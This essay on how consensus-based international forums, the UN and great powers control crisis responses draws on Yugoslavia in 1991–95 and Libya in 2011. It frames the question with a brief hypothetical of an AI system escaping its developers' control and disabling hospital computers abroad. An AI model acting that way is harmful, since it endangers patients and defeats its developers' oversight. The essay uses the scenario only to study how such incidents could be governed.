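# Who controls the response to a serious AI incident: consensus forums, great powers and the historical record

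## What consensus bodies are and what it means to control a response

Many international organisations decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes unless a member formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) work this way, and a future international forum on artificial intelligence might too. The rule makes it hard to respond to a crisis when members disagree. Some consensus bodies have kept control of the response, some have asked the United Nations or a stronger state to take over, and others have taken no part while outside states acted without them.

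Suppose a company in one country builds an AI system that escapes its developers' control and disables hospital computers in a second country. This would be a serious AI incident, meaning one in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or acts outside its developers' control, with effects that may cross borders. A forum to which both countries belong meets within days. The injured country wants the system switched off and wants to send its own investigators into the company's data centre. The home state, which has legal authority over the company, wants to finish its own inquiry first. A third member doubts that the forum should give orders at all. Who decides whether to switch the system off, who inspects it and when it may run again?

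### Silence as assent

Consensus treats silence as agreement. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006), a decision stands if no participating state has expressed an objection, and an absent state does not count as objecting. The WTO's test is nearly the same. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) defines it as the absence of a formal objection from any member present, which gives each of the 166 members a veto. Decisions are made without a vote. The chair listens to the debate, judges whether members agree and asks whether there is consensus. If no one objects, the chair declares the matter settled, often with the words "It is so decided", according to InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties.

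A body can also decide between meetings through a silence procedure, in which a text becomes a decision if no one objects by a deadline. In the OSCE, the 57 states must first agree by consensus to use the procedure, so a government that wants to delay the response to an emergency can object first to the procedure and then to the text.

Unanimity requires more than consensus, since it implies that everyone votes in favor. The Helsinki Commission, in *Challenges in the OSCE* (2017), describes consensus as the more tacit kind of agreement. But a body can vote unanimously without reaching consensus. In 2018 a UN conference on small arms adopted its final document by 98 votes to none. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, do not count this as consensus in the strictest sense, because the conference had to vote separately on disputed paragraphs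 about ammunition.

Since silence is enough for consensus, a member can let a text through and still disown some or all of it. When a UN working group on cyber security adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs, objecting to references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals. Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from the whole of a UN framework on managing ammunition. After lengthy negotiations, the official record stated that the ammunition group had adopted its report "without a vote", avoiding the words "by consensus". Members sometimes dispute whether there was a consensus at all. UNCITRAL (2007), from the UN's commission on trade law, recounts that in 1973 African members denied there had been consensus on part of a decision which the commission's own report called unanimous. This matters in a crisis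 because a government that merely kept quiet has not promised money or help.

### The single objector

The best-known drawback of the consensus rule is that one member can stop everyone else. In 2024 India refused to let the WTO adopt an investment agreement that 126 members had negotiated and that would have bound only those members. India objects on principle to WTO negotiations that some members have not approved, and it wanted older issues dealt with first. The United States has repeatedly blocked a proposal to appoint judges to the WTO's appeal body. By Van den Bossche's account, Colombia put the proposal forward for the 86th time in April 2025, on behalf of 130 members, and the United States blocked it again. A member can even object to a meeting's agenda, which is how the United States denied Venezuela a dispute panel when the WTO was due to take up Venezuela's request.

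This kind of blockage can last for decades. The Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed negotiating forum in Geneva, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Ebo and Prizeman add that the consensus rule lets other states "hide behind" the one delegation that speaks up, so a lone objection is poor evidence that the objector is isolated.

The consensus rule also affects the texts that do pass. Negotiators who know that one objection will block a text remove whatever would provoke it, which can produce a "lowest common denominator" result. Governments first envisaged that the UN's 2001 conference on small arms would negotiate a binding treaty, but it produced political commitments instead. Consensus may not have been the only reason. At the review conference five years later, disagreement over civilian gun ownership and transfers to armed groups prevented any outcome document,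 and the members did not pursue a vote even though their rules allowed one.

Governments know all this and mostly keep the consensus rule anyway. Small states value it because it gives them, at least in theory, an equal voice. Van den Bossche offers a weightier argument, that a minority is unlikely to carry out a majority decision that goes against its vital interests. In the hospital example, a majority of the forum could vote to have the AI system switched off, but the vote may have no effect if the servers are in the home state and its government rejects the order.

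### Majority votes and the veto of the five

Under majority voting, a single objector cannot block a decision. In the committees of the UN General Assembly, each member has one vote, a majority of those voting yes or no decides, and abstentions are not counted. Many bodies allow majority voting but rarely use it. WTO members may vote when consensus fails, but have done so in very few instances in thirty years. The conferences that review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may decide by a two-thirds majority, after a 48-hour pause for further talks, but have never adopted a decision that way. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, found that the General Assembly passed roughly three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote. Lockwood Payton argues that states in such bodies bargain "in the shadow of the vote": each has some idea of how a vote would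 go, and those who would lose it have the most reason to prefer consensus.

Procedural reform cannot remove a consensus rule written into a founding treaty. The South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) notes that the WTO's rules of procedure could add notice periods or silence procedures but could not alter the consensus standard in the treaty, which takes precedence over them.

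Much can still depend on how the chair rules. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010, the Mexican foreign secretary, Patricia Espinosa, gavelled a decision through over Bolivia's objections (Associated Press 2010). Her defence, quoted in the title of Wagner's (2010) *The rule of consensus doesn't mean unanimity*, was true in general but did not answer Bolivia, because consensus requires that no state formally objects. She had unusual freedom to act because the climate talks had never agreed on their rules of procedure, according to *A climate of consensus*, an analysis from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA). In 2013, the president of the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations ruled the other way when North Korea, Iran and Syria objected. Some delegations argued that such broad support amounted to consensus, but the president disagreed. The treaty's supporters then took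 the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

The UN Security Council combines a majority rule with a veto for its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a substantive decision needs nine votes from the fifteen members and fails if any permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision. Resolution 2504 of 2020, discussed on the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council, passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, as Security Council Report notes in *UN Security Council Working Methods*. In a consensus body, by contrast, even the smallest member can block a decision, often on procedure as well as substance.

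The member whose conduct is in question can also block a decision. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on certain measures for settling that dispute peacefully, but most consensus bodies have no similar rule. The OSCE has a partial remedy, "consensus minus one", for a "clear, gross and uncorrected violation" of its commitments, and its members used it to suspend Yugoslavia in July 1992. A second exception, which the OSCE has never used, would let ministers send two members in a dispute to conciliation without their consent. In the hospital example, the home state would be the government under criticism and would still participate fully in any decision about that criticism.

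### What regional bodies may do without the Security Council

Even agreement among its members is sometimes not enough for a regional organisation. Chapter VIII of the UN Charter defines the role of these organisations in three articles. Article 52 allows them to deal with matters of peace and security that suit regional action. It also requires their members to make "every effort" to settle local disputes through them before going to the Security Council. The Council can still investigate disputes itself, and any state may still bring one to it.

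Article 53 allows the Council to use regional bodies for enforcement under its own authority, but forbids those bodies from taking enforcement action without its authorisation. The only exception concerned the enemy states of the Second World War. Article 54 requires that the Council be kept fully informed of what regional bodies are doing or considering to maintain peace.

A regional body can therefore mediate on its own authority. Before it can take enforcement action, its members must agree among themselves and then win nine votes in the Security Council with no veto. The five permanent members, some of them from outside the region, can therefore each block enforcement. None of the three articles defines "enforcement action" or specifies whether authorisation may come after the event, which leaves room for dispute. Chapter VIII also covers only regional arrangements, so a worldwide technical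 body has whatever powers its members have given it.

### Five questions about control

To control the response to a crisis is to decide what to do about it, who does it and when it ends. Discussing the crisis is something else, and so is endorsing a decision that others have already made. The forum in the hospital example could meet every day and issue a statement after each meeting while company engineers and home-state officials settled everything of consequence between them. Five questions help to locate control in a real case:

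1. Who took charge first?
2. Where did the members disagree? They may differ over the facts, over blame, or only over the remedy.
3. Who set the terms, such as the conditions of a ceasefire or the deadline for an inspection?
4. Whose money, troops or technical means did the response use?
5. What was left to the body?

These questions often have different answers. A regional organisation may send the first mediators and end up monitoring a settlement that somebody else wrote. It may also borrow aircraft or laboratories from a richer state and remain in charge, as long as it decides what they are used for. Who wrote the terms is usually the best guide to who is in control, though whoever supplies the means can gain a say over the terms by threatening to withdraw that support.

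### Five outcomes

A consensus body has *kept control* when its own members agree on the terms of the response and the body sees them through. In a *hand-over*, the body asks the UN or an outside state to take charge. In a *bypass*, outside states act without the body's request or against its wishes. In *ratification*, powerful states settle the response among themselves, and the body then adopts or carries out their terms. In a *blockage*, the body reaches no decision and nobody else takes charge.

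In the hospital example, the forum keeps control if its members agree on a shutdown and an inspection and supervise both. It hands over control if it asks the Security Council or a state with better engineers to run the response. The injured country and two allies bypass the forum if they cut the system's network connections on their own. If the home state and one other great power (a state able to act on the crisis without the forum's help) privately agree on a restart date and the forum then approves it, the outcome is ratification. If the forum argues while the system keeps running, the outcome is blockage.

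Some of these are easy to confuse. Deadlock inside a body counts as blockage only if outside states also stay out, and it becomes a bypass once one of them steps in uninvited. Ratification is the hardest to detect because the minutes show an ordinary consensus decision. A member may have stayed silent because it liked the terms, or because it knew powerful states had an outside option, meaning what they could obtain alone or with a few partners if the body refused. Only the history of the negotiation can show which reason applied.

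A single crisis can have different outcomes at different stages. The forum might deadlock in the first week, two governments might reach a settlement in the third, and the forum might adopt it in the fifth. That would be blockage followed by ratification. A single label for the whole crisis would hide the change, so each phase needs its own description.

Whether a body controlled the response is a separate question from whether the response stopped the harm, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. A home state that shuts down a dangerous system within hours, before the forum can meet, has bypassed the forum and may have saved lives. The Arms Trade Treaty exists because states took it out of a conference that could not agree on it. A body can also keep control of a response that fails.

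The seven historical cases, five from regional organisations and two from technical bodies, were chosen to differ in outcome. They can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how common it is. If outside states bypassed the consensus body in three of the seven cases, that would not mean they do so in three-sevenths of all cases.

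## The European Community in Yugoslavia, 1991–1995

In the summer of 1991 the European Community took charge of the international response to the break-up of Yugoslavia. Its twelve members made foreign policy together only when all of them agreed. The Community lost control in several steps, and by November 1995 American diplomats were running the peace talks at an air base in Ohio, where the Europeans complained of being shut out.

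Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics, the largest of which was Serbia. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, wanted either a centralised Yugoslavia under Serbian dominance or a Greater Serbia that included the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991. Slovenia also seized its border posts, and the federal army moved to take them back.

### The Brioni Agreement

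Within three days the Community sent a "troika" of foreign ministers, from Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, to mediate. "This is the hour of Europe, not the hour of the Americans," said Jacques Poos of Luxembourg as he left. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported the remark and added that Washington regarded the crisis as primarily a European affair, so the Community had no rival as mediator.

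The troika made three demands: a ceasefire, a three-month suspension of the independence declarations, and the appointment of Stipe Mesić, a Croat whom Serbia had blocked, as head of the federal presidency. Mesić got the post in the early hours of 1 July. The parties accepted the other two demands on 7 July, on the Adriatic island of Brioni. Under the European Community's *Joint Declaration* (1991), Slovenian police would control the border crossings, customs revenue would remain federal, the army would return to barracks, and talks on Yugoslavia's future would begin by 1 August. Between 30 and 50 unarmed observers would monitor the agreement for as long as all the parties wanted them.

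The Community kept control in Slovenia. It wrote the main terms and supplied the observers, and the war there ended. But this was an easy case. *Rooting for a Serbian-Dominated Yugoslavia?* (Methfessel, 2025), a study of newly opened British files, notes that the army gave up in Slovenia because Serbia would not support the campaign. Milošević was content to see Slovenia leave, but he was not prepared to let Croatia go on the same terms because it had a large Serb minority.

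### The Hague conference

From late July the federal army and Serb militias seized parts of Croatia and drove out the Croats who lived there. The Community enlarged its monitoring mission, at least on paper. On 17 September the French daily La Truffe (1991) reported in *Friendly diplomats in the Yugoslav trenches* that only 80 of 300 promised observers had arrived. A few days later another newspaper put the figure at 200. The observers were unarmed and had no working ceasefire to monitor.

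On 7 September the Community opened a peace conference in The Hague under Lord Carrington, a former British foreign secretary. It had meant to make a ceasefire a condition for talks, but the parties broke the one they signed on 2 September and the talks began anyway. On 10 October, as the army shelled the port of Dubrovnik, the Dutch foreign minister, Hans van den Broek, announced that the Community would decide on recognising individual republics if there was no general settlement within two months.

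Carrington's draft settlement would have turned Yugoslavia into a loose association of sovereign states with strong rights for minorities. Every republic accepted it except Serbia, whose president, Milošević, wanted the borders moved. On 28 October the twelve member states told Serbia that the conference would continue without it unless it accepted by 5 November. Serbia refused, but Carrington suspended the conference, still hoping for a settlement that included Serbia.

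By then the twelve member states had agreed on a plan and a deadline, but Serbia could still reject the plan. The member states imposed trade sanctions in November, but they had disagreed even about economic pressure. According to Methfessel, Britain had wanted the October ultimatum to mention a UN oil embargo, and only Belgium and Germany had supported the idea.

### The dispute over troops

The members had already disagreed about sending soldiers. In September the Dutch presidency, supported by France and Germany, proposed sending a force from the Western European Union (WEU), a nine-nation defence body linked to the Community, to help stop the fighting. Britain, backed by Denmark and Portugal, opposed the plan, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration.

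When the ministers met on 19 September, France and Germany urged them to seek UN approval for a large peacekeeping force. Instead, the WEU would only study how to support the monitors, and the declaration ruled out military intervention. The Los Angeles Times, in *Peace Force for Yugoslavia Rejected by EC*, described the outcome as a British victory. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, had argued against intervention by citing Northern Ireland, where British troops had by then spent 22 years. According to Methfessel, Britain also thought that a larger Community role in defence, which France hoped to build, would weaken NATO, and it did not believe that its vital interests were at stake.

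Britain's objection to a peacekeeping force probably made less difference than it seems. All twelve ministers agreed that peacekeepers would be pointless without a firm ceasefire, and that every warring party would have to ask for them. Serbia's foreign minister said that troops sent without consent would be an invasion. Even with Britain's agreement, the force would have had to wait for a ceasefire that nobody could enforce.

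### The dispute over recognition

Germany firmly supported Yugoslav unity in the first half of 1991, as Martens (2023) showed in *Yours sincerely, Hans-Dietrich Genscher*, using German foreign ministry files that were closed until 2022. It came to back Slovenia and Croatia as the war in Croatia worsened. On 27 November the chancellor, Helmut Kohl, announced that Germany would recognise both republics before Christmas, according to the Slovenian history *Nemčija in slovenska osamosvojitev* (2021).

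Britain wanted recognition to come last, as part of an overall settlement. A Foreign Office telegram had argued in July that Slovenia and Croatia would have no reason to negotiate once they were recognised. Carrington warned in a letter of 2 December that Bosnia would probably ask for independence too (quoted in Galtung 1993, *Germany, the EU and former Yugoslavia*). The UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, wrote to the German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, that early and selective recognition could widen the war. Genscher answered that refusing recognition would encourage the federal army in its policy of conquest.

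The ministers agreed a compromise on 16 December. Their declaration, which the UN circulated as the Security Council's *Letter dated 17 December 1991*, invited republics to apply by 23 December for recognition. An arbitration commission would advise on the applications, and on 15 January 1992 the Community would recognise the republics that met its conditions on matters such as democracy, minority rights and borders.

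Britain gave way for reasons that had little to do with Yugoslavia. Hurd recalls in his memoirs, cited by Methfessel, that Genscher reminded him of Kohl's help to Britain a week earlier at Maastricht, where the members negotiated the treaty creating the European Union. Robert Cooper, a Foreign Office planner, wrote the following month, "Germany is more important to us than Yugoslavia." Methfessel does not think German pressure explains everything, because the October deadline, which Hurd had supported, had already put recognition on the calendar.

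Germany then moved ahead of its partners. On 19 December Genscher told the cabinet that Germany could announce recognition before Christmas if the two republics confirmed that they met the conditions, which left no time for the commission's advice. A German commentary of 21 December, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *A New Chapter in German Foreign Policy* (1991), called this open disregard for the Community's formula. Genscher insisted twenty years later that Germany had only made preparations in December and had recognised the republics on 15 January with everyone else. The decision did formally take effect on that date, but the December announcement had committed Germany before the commission reported.

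The commission's report made little difference to the other members either. It favoured recognising Macedonia and advised waiting on Croatia, but the Community did the opposite, as Gnesotto (1994) points out in *Lessons of Yugoslavia*. The Community recognised Croatia partly because one member would not wait. It withheld recognition from Macedonia because Greece objected and had made its signature of the Maastricht treaty conditional on the others not recognising Macedonia.

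Historians still disagree about the consequences of recognition. Critics of Germany hold that it helped bring on the war in Bosnia, which the Community recognised in April 1992 as fighting spread there. Germany's defenders credit it with ending the fighting between Serbs and Croats. Martens argues that Serb forces were preparing for war in Bosnia by late 1991, and that delaying recognition by some months could hardly have prevented it. Marie-Janine Calic, a historian critical of Bonn, told him in 2012 that the war would probably have come in any case. Recognition more clearly weakened the Community's own position, because it was the main thing the Community had to offer, and Slovenia and Croatia had now received it without a general settlement in return.

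### The hand-over to the United Nations

The UN had entered the crisis in a supporting role. On 25 September 1991, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 713, which gave full support to the Community's efforts, imposed an arms embargo on the whole of Yugoslavia and invited the secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, to help. Two weeks later he appointed Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state, as his envoy.

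The Community's members could not agree on a force of their own, so they turned to the Security Council in November. On 20 November Hurd told the House of Commons that Serbian and Croatian leaders had accepted UN peacekeepers in principle. He took this to place the responsibility on the UN (Hansard, 1991). When asked, he said there were no plans to send British troops. The declaration of 16 December then pressed for the early deployment of a UN force, and these requests in effect handed responsibility from the Community to the UN.

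Vance's first ceasefire, signed in Geneva on 23 November, collapsed almost immediately. He obtained another in Sarajevo on 2 January 1992, and on 21 February the Security Council created the United Nations Protection Force (UNPROFOR). Its job in Croatia was to demilitarise the Serb-held areas and protect the people living there (United Nations 1996). The truce was far from perfect, but Croatia did not launch its next big offensive until January 1993. Vance had succeeded where the Community's mediators had failed, though both sides had said they wanted peacekeepers.

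After the hand-over, the UN set the terms of the peacekeeping, but the Community kept the political talks and its own monitors. Security Council Resolution 743 (1992) described the UN force, UNPROFOR, as an interim arrangement while the Community's conference sought a political settlement.

War in Bosnia ended this division of labour. UNPROFOR's original mandate covered only Croatia, and the 40 military observers whom the UN sent to the Bosnian region of Mostar on 30 April 1992 had to leave two weeks later. From August the two organisations mediated together through a joint conference, with Vance representing the UN and David Owen, another former British foreign secretary, representing the Community. Their plan kept Bosnia as one state, and the Bosnian Serbs rejected it. Owen and Thorvald Stoltenberg, who succeeded Vance, then proposed a partition that let Serb and Croat forces keep much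 of the territory they had conquered. That plan was rejected for the last time at a meeting of the Community's foreign ministers in December 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The mediators still wrote the terms but could not make the parties accept them.

### The Contact Group

Owen concluded that the talks needed the United States and Russia. The United States was willing to get involved but not to join his conference. It did not want to deal with twelve governments, or with a troika in which Greece, then holding the presidency, pursued a policy at odds with US policy. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany instead formed a contact group, a small informal group of powerful states that negotiates over a crisis outside the formal organisation. Their ministers first met in this format in London on 26 April 1994.

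The European Union, formed in November 1993, had observer status. *The Contact Group and Its Impact on the European Institutional Structure* (Schwegmann, 2000) reports that the Netherlands, Greece and Italy complained about their exclusion. The Dutch had supplied a relatively large share of the UN's soldiers in Bosnia.

The group's plan gave 51 per cent of Bosnia to a federation of Muslims and Croats and 49 per cent to the Bosnian Serbs. It was drawn up without the warring parties, who could accept or reject it but not negotiate changes. Accounts differ on who wrote it. Schwegmann traces it mainly to European ideas, while Reljic (1994) wrote in *Satellite Maps*, an article in the Belgrade magazine Vreme, that the map came from Washington. In both accounts, the Union's institutions had little to do with it. Vreme reported in *The Game Of Yes And No* that they accepted the map on 5 July, a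 day before the warring parties saw it.

The five powers bypassed the twelve member states, which ratified the change afterwards. Owen had encouraged it, but the twelve had not collectively asked the five to take over, and several objected.

The Bosnian Serbs, who held about 72 per cent of the country, rejected the plan. The Contact Group also worked by consensus, and its five members could not agree on how to respond. The United States favoured lifting the arms embargo and bombing the Serbs. Britain and France, which had soldiers in Bosnia, threatened to withdraw them if the United States acted alone, and Russia opposed air strikes. At a meeting in December 1994 the group issued what Reuters (1994) called a bland communiqué, and the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, said that no military expert believed bombing could end the war.

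### The bombing and the Dayton talks

The military balance changed in the summer of 1995. Bosnian Serb forces overran the UN-protected enclaves of Srebrenica and Žepa and massacred Muslims from Srebrenica. The Croatian army recaptured the Krajina, the main Serb-held region of Croatia, and advanced with Bosnian government troops in western Bosnia. Britain, France and the Netherlands sent 10,000 well-armed troops to Sarajevo, where they could protect the UN's peacekeepers. At the end of August NATO began a bombing campaign against the Bosnian Serbs.

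American officials had shown their allies the principles of a settlement in mid-August. On 8 September, while the bombing continued, the foreign ministers of Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia accepted them in Geneva. The US envoy, Richard Holbrooke, and the Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, jointly chaired the meeting. Holbrooke later attributed the breakthrough to the bombing and the American diplomacy that went with it. Bildt emphasised that Washington had come to accept a Serb entity within Bosnia and was now prepared to back a settlement with a strong NATO-led force. Because all of this happened within a few weeks, nobody can say with confidence which part was decisive.

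The final talks opened at an air base near Dayton, Ohio, on 1 November and lasted three weeks. The Americans controlled the negotiations on territory and other central questions, as well as the flow of news from the base. Bildt nominally led the British, French and German teams but had no authority over them, and the British and French objected that he could not always speak for their governments. The agreement kept the two entities and the 51–49 split of the 1994 plan, as Schwegmann notes, so European ideas survived in the text even though the Union no longer decided what went into it.

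### Disagreement, lack of force and the failures of others

The Community may have lost control because its members disagreed, or because it could not use force even when they agreed. Serbia's refusal in November 1991 supports the second explanation, as does Martens, who stresses that the Community could not have backed a security guarantee for Bosnia. Germany's constitution, as then understood, barred the country from sending troops outside NATO territory.

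Britain and France had capable armies in 1991, and in 1995 they used them. The Community lacked a force of its own largely because its members disagreed about whether it should have one. The dispute over recognition was not about military means. The Contact Group's members had far more force than they needed, but for over a year they could not agree to use it. Disagreement therefore explains more of the record than a lack of military force does. It does not explain everything, because in September 1991 none of the twelve members proposed to fight Serbia.

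Singling out the Community may also be unfair. Gnesotto, writing at the end of 1993, found the same contradictions throughout the West and thought that the United States had never had a coherent policy on Yugoslavia. She also thought that the nearly 24,000 UN troops then in the region made a large operation against Serbia impossible. The historian Glaurdić judges that Western leaders failed even more badly in Bosnia between 1992 and 1995 than they had in 1991. Cviic puts more blame on the earlier period, arguing that the Western habit of not intervening took hold during the wars in Slovenia and Croatia, when the Community was in the lead.

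The dates suggest that moving control of the response from the European Community to other bodies did not by itself resolve the conflict. UNPROFOR had existed for more than three years when Srebrenica fell, and the United States had belonged to the Contact Group for sixteen months before NATO's bombing campaign began.

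## The African Union and the Arab League in Libya, 2011

When civil war broke out in Libya in early 2011, the two regional organisations it belonged to asked for different things. The African Union (AU), which then had 53 members, rejected foreign military intervention and offered to mediate. The Arab League asked the UN Security Council for a no-fly zone. Western governments took up the League's request and went ahead without the AU. The European Community had lost control of the response in Yugoslavia over four years, but the bombing of Libya began only nine days after the AU adopted its plan on 10 March 2011.

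Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had met protests with force. Parts of his army and government defected to the opposition, which took the eastern city of Benghazi and formed a Transitional National Council to speak for it. By mid-March Gaddafi's troops had retaken much of the country and were threatening Benghazi.

### The African Union's roadmap

The AU handles crises through its Peace and Security Council, which has fifteen member states. On 10 March their heads of state and government met on Libya, and Gaddafi's representative addressed them. The African Union's *Communiqué of the 265th meeting* (2011) sets out the plan they adopted, which became known as the roadmap. The roadmap called for an immediate end to all hostilities, the Libyan authorities' cooperation in delivering aid, protection for foreigners (including African migrant workers), and political reforms to remove the causes of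 the crisis. The communiqué also rejected any foreign military intervention, "whatever its form".

To carry out the roadmap, the AU set up a committee made up of the presidents of Mauritania, Congo, Mali, South Africa and Uganda, and Jean Ping, who chaired the AU's Commission. The committee was to talk to all the Libyan parties, bring them into a dialogue about reform, and seek support from the UN, the Arab League and the European Union. On 19 March the committee added that an "inclusive transitional period" should lead to the reforms.

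Neither text settled whether Gaddafi would stay in power. The communiqué condemned both the indiscriminate use of force, "whoever it comes from", and the transformation of peaceful demonstrations into an armed rebellion. It also took note of the government's stated commitment to reform. A mediator might well write that way to keep both sides talking, but the rebels had little reason to like the wording.

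### The Arab League's request

The League had suspended Libya's participation on 22 February, so Gaddafi's government had no seat from which to object when the League's ministers met in Cairo on 12 March. In a resolution that the UN circulated with the League of Arab States' *Letter dated 14 March 2011 from the Permanent Observer* (2011), the ministers asked the Security Council to impose a no-fly zone immediately and to establish safe havens in areas under bombardment. They also declared that the Libyan authorities had forfeited all legitimacy, and they agreed to work with the rebels' council. Yet in the preamble they rejected "all forms of foreign intervention in Libya", although enforcing the zone would require foreign aircraft.

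The League adopted this by consensus, but *The new politics of protection?* (Bellamy and Williams, 2011) reports that only eleven of its members attended, most of them from the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies. Algeria and Syria reportedly opposed the text, though Algerian diplomats later denied having objected.

Bellamy and Williams admit that nobody understands well why the League, which had long opposed humanitarian intervention, took this step. Gaddafi was a rival of the Gulf monarchies and had insulted their leaders in person. At a 2003 summit he said the Saudi crown prince's past was "a pack of lies". Al Jazeera's reporting had stirred up Arab public opinion against him, and some governments may have hoped that a crisis in Libya would distract from their own troubles.

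The League could not lawfully enforce a no-fly zone without the Security Council's authorisation under Chapter VIII of the UN Charter. Its request therefore handed the matter to the Council, and the ministers did not say who should enforce the zone or when it should end.

### How Resolution 1973 passed

The Security Council had already imposed sanctions on Gaddafi's government in Resolution 1970, which passed unanimously on 26 February. Russia had made clear that it did not regard that vote as a step towards force. Britain and France then drafted a resolution on a no-fly zone, but their diplomats doubted the Council would accept it, and the United States was unconvinced.

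The League's request helped change the American position. On 15 March, after what one report called an "extremely contentious" meeting at the White House, President Obama sided with the officials who wanted to intervene. American diplomats then lobbied other Council members. Bellamy and Williams think this was particularly important for the votes of Russia and South Africa.

The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It banned flights over Libya and authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), China's ambassador said he had not blocked the resolution because China attached great importance to the requests of the Arab League and the AU. His reference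 to the AU was odd, because a week earlier it had rejected military intervention of any kind.

Brazil and Russia complained that the resolution went further than the League had asked. They had a point, since the League had not asked for "all necessary measures". But it had asked for safe havens from shelling as well as a flight ban, and protecting a town from artillery would probably have required attacking the artillery.

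The resolution gave the two regional bodies very different roles. It noted the AU's decision to send its committee to Libya, but it asked the League's members to help protect civilians and required states enforcing the flight ban to notify the League's secretary-general.

All three African members of the Council, Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa, voted in favour. If two of them had abstained, the resolution would not have had the nine votes it needed. Nigeria's ambassador welcomed the fact that the resolution ruled out a foreign occupation and supported a political solution. South Africa, whose president, Jacob Zuma, sat on the AU's committee, endorsed the committee's mission when explaining its vote. The UN's summary has no statement from Gabon. Nigeria and South Africa seem to have believed they could support both the use of force to protect civilians and the AU's mediation. South Africa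 soon changed its mind about using force, and Beresford (2015), in *A responsibility to protect Africa from the West?*, counts it among the fiercest critics of the campaign that followed.

### The committee's journey to Libya

The day after the vote, the AU told the Security Council that its committee would fly to Tripoli on 19 March and to Benghazi on 21 March, and asked for assurance that the trip would be safe. The UN circulated the request with the Security Council's *Letter dated 18 March 2011 from the President of the Security Council* (2011). On 19 March the committee met in Nouakchott, Mauritania. Leaders of the intervening states met in Paris the same day, and the air campaign started immediately afterwards.

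The presidents now planned to reach Libya on 20 March, and both sides had agreed to see them. The committee asked for permission to fly, which the flight ban required, but "this request was denied", according to the African Union's *Report of the Chairperson of the Commission* (2011). The passage does not identify who refused.

The AU tried again in Addis Ababa on 25 March, at a meeting with Libya's neighbours and its international partners. The participants agreed on the elements of the roadmap. Gaddafi's representatives accepted it unconditionally, but the rebels' council did not attend. Four days later, foreign ministers met in London with leaders from the UN, the Arab League, the European Union, NATO and the Organization of the Islamic Conference. They created a Libya Contact Group to provide "leadership and overall political direction" to the international effort. No African state was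 a member, according to ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute. The AU and seven African countries could only observe.

NATO took sole command of the air operations on 31 March from US Africa Command, which had coordinated them from Stuttgart. Less than two weeks after the committee first tried to fly to Libya, other organisations were directing both the diplomacy and the use of force. The AU had to ask NATO's permission to fly its presidents to Tripoli.

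They got there on 10 April, and Gaddafi accepted the roadmap. Zuma then left without going on to Benghazi (African Arguments, *Gadaffi and the AU*). The rest of the delegation arrived there the next day, and the rebels rejected the plan. The World (2016), an American news outlet, attributed the rejection to the rebels' belief that Gaddafi controlled the AU, since he had given large sums to it and to individual African governments. On 13 April the Contact Group declared that Gaddafi must leave power. Two weeks later the AU welcomed his acceptance of the roadmap and reaffirmed the plan, but without the rebels it had no agreement to carry out.

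### The gatekeeper argument

Bellamy and Williams describe regional organisations as "gatekeepers" to the Security Council. A regional body that takes a position early influences whether the Council discusses a crisis, how governments describe the problem, and which responses they consider possible. It can make intervention easier by asking for it, or give reluctant Council members grounds for doing nothing.

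The United States changed its position within three days of the Arab League's request, and China cited the request to explain why it had not used its veto. Bellamy and Williams conclude that Resolution 1973 would have been "unthinkable" without the request, but they also give weight to the danger in Benghazi and to Gaddafi's lack of allies. All of these factors favored intervention in the same week, so it is difficult to say how much the request would have achieved on its own.

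Syria provides some evidence that a regional body can also block a Security Council response. In April and May 2011 the League had not criticised the Syrian government for killing protesters. Lebanon, which represented the League on the Council, blocked even a press statement on the killings. The statement needed unanimity, and China and Russia were reportedly willing in principle to issue one. But Lebanon also had its own reason to block it, because Hezbollah, an armed movement close to Syria, could destabilise the country. The United States and the European Union still imposed sanctions on Syria outside the Council.

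The AU's experience is harder to reconcile with the argument. Like the League, the AU was a regional body with a claim to speak on Libya, and it had explicitly rejected intervention, yet the Council authorised force a week later. The European Union's leaders had met on 11 March, the day after the AU's decision, and said they would consider all necessary options for protecting civilians if there was a clear legal basis and "support from the region". They did not treat the AU's rejection as the region's position, and the League gave them the support they wanted on 12 March.

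Bellamy and Williams warn that Council members may in future go "forum shopping", choosing whichever regional organisation shares their view. It looks as though this had already happened in Libya. Once the African Union and the Arab League had taken different positions, the Western powers used the one that permitted what Britain and France already wanted to do. They did not invent the League's request, since the Gulf states had their own quarrel with Gaddafi and the Obama administration had not yet endorsed a no-fly zone.

 

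A regional body's refusal is not enough on its own, but it matters if the body can influence votes on the Council. On Libya, the AU came close to having a veto through its three members, but it could not make them vote in line with its communiqué. Bellamy and Williams's other case, Côte d'Ivoire, does not help settle the point, because the AU and the West African bloc ECOWAS took the same side there.

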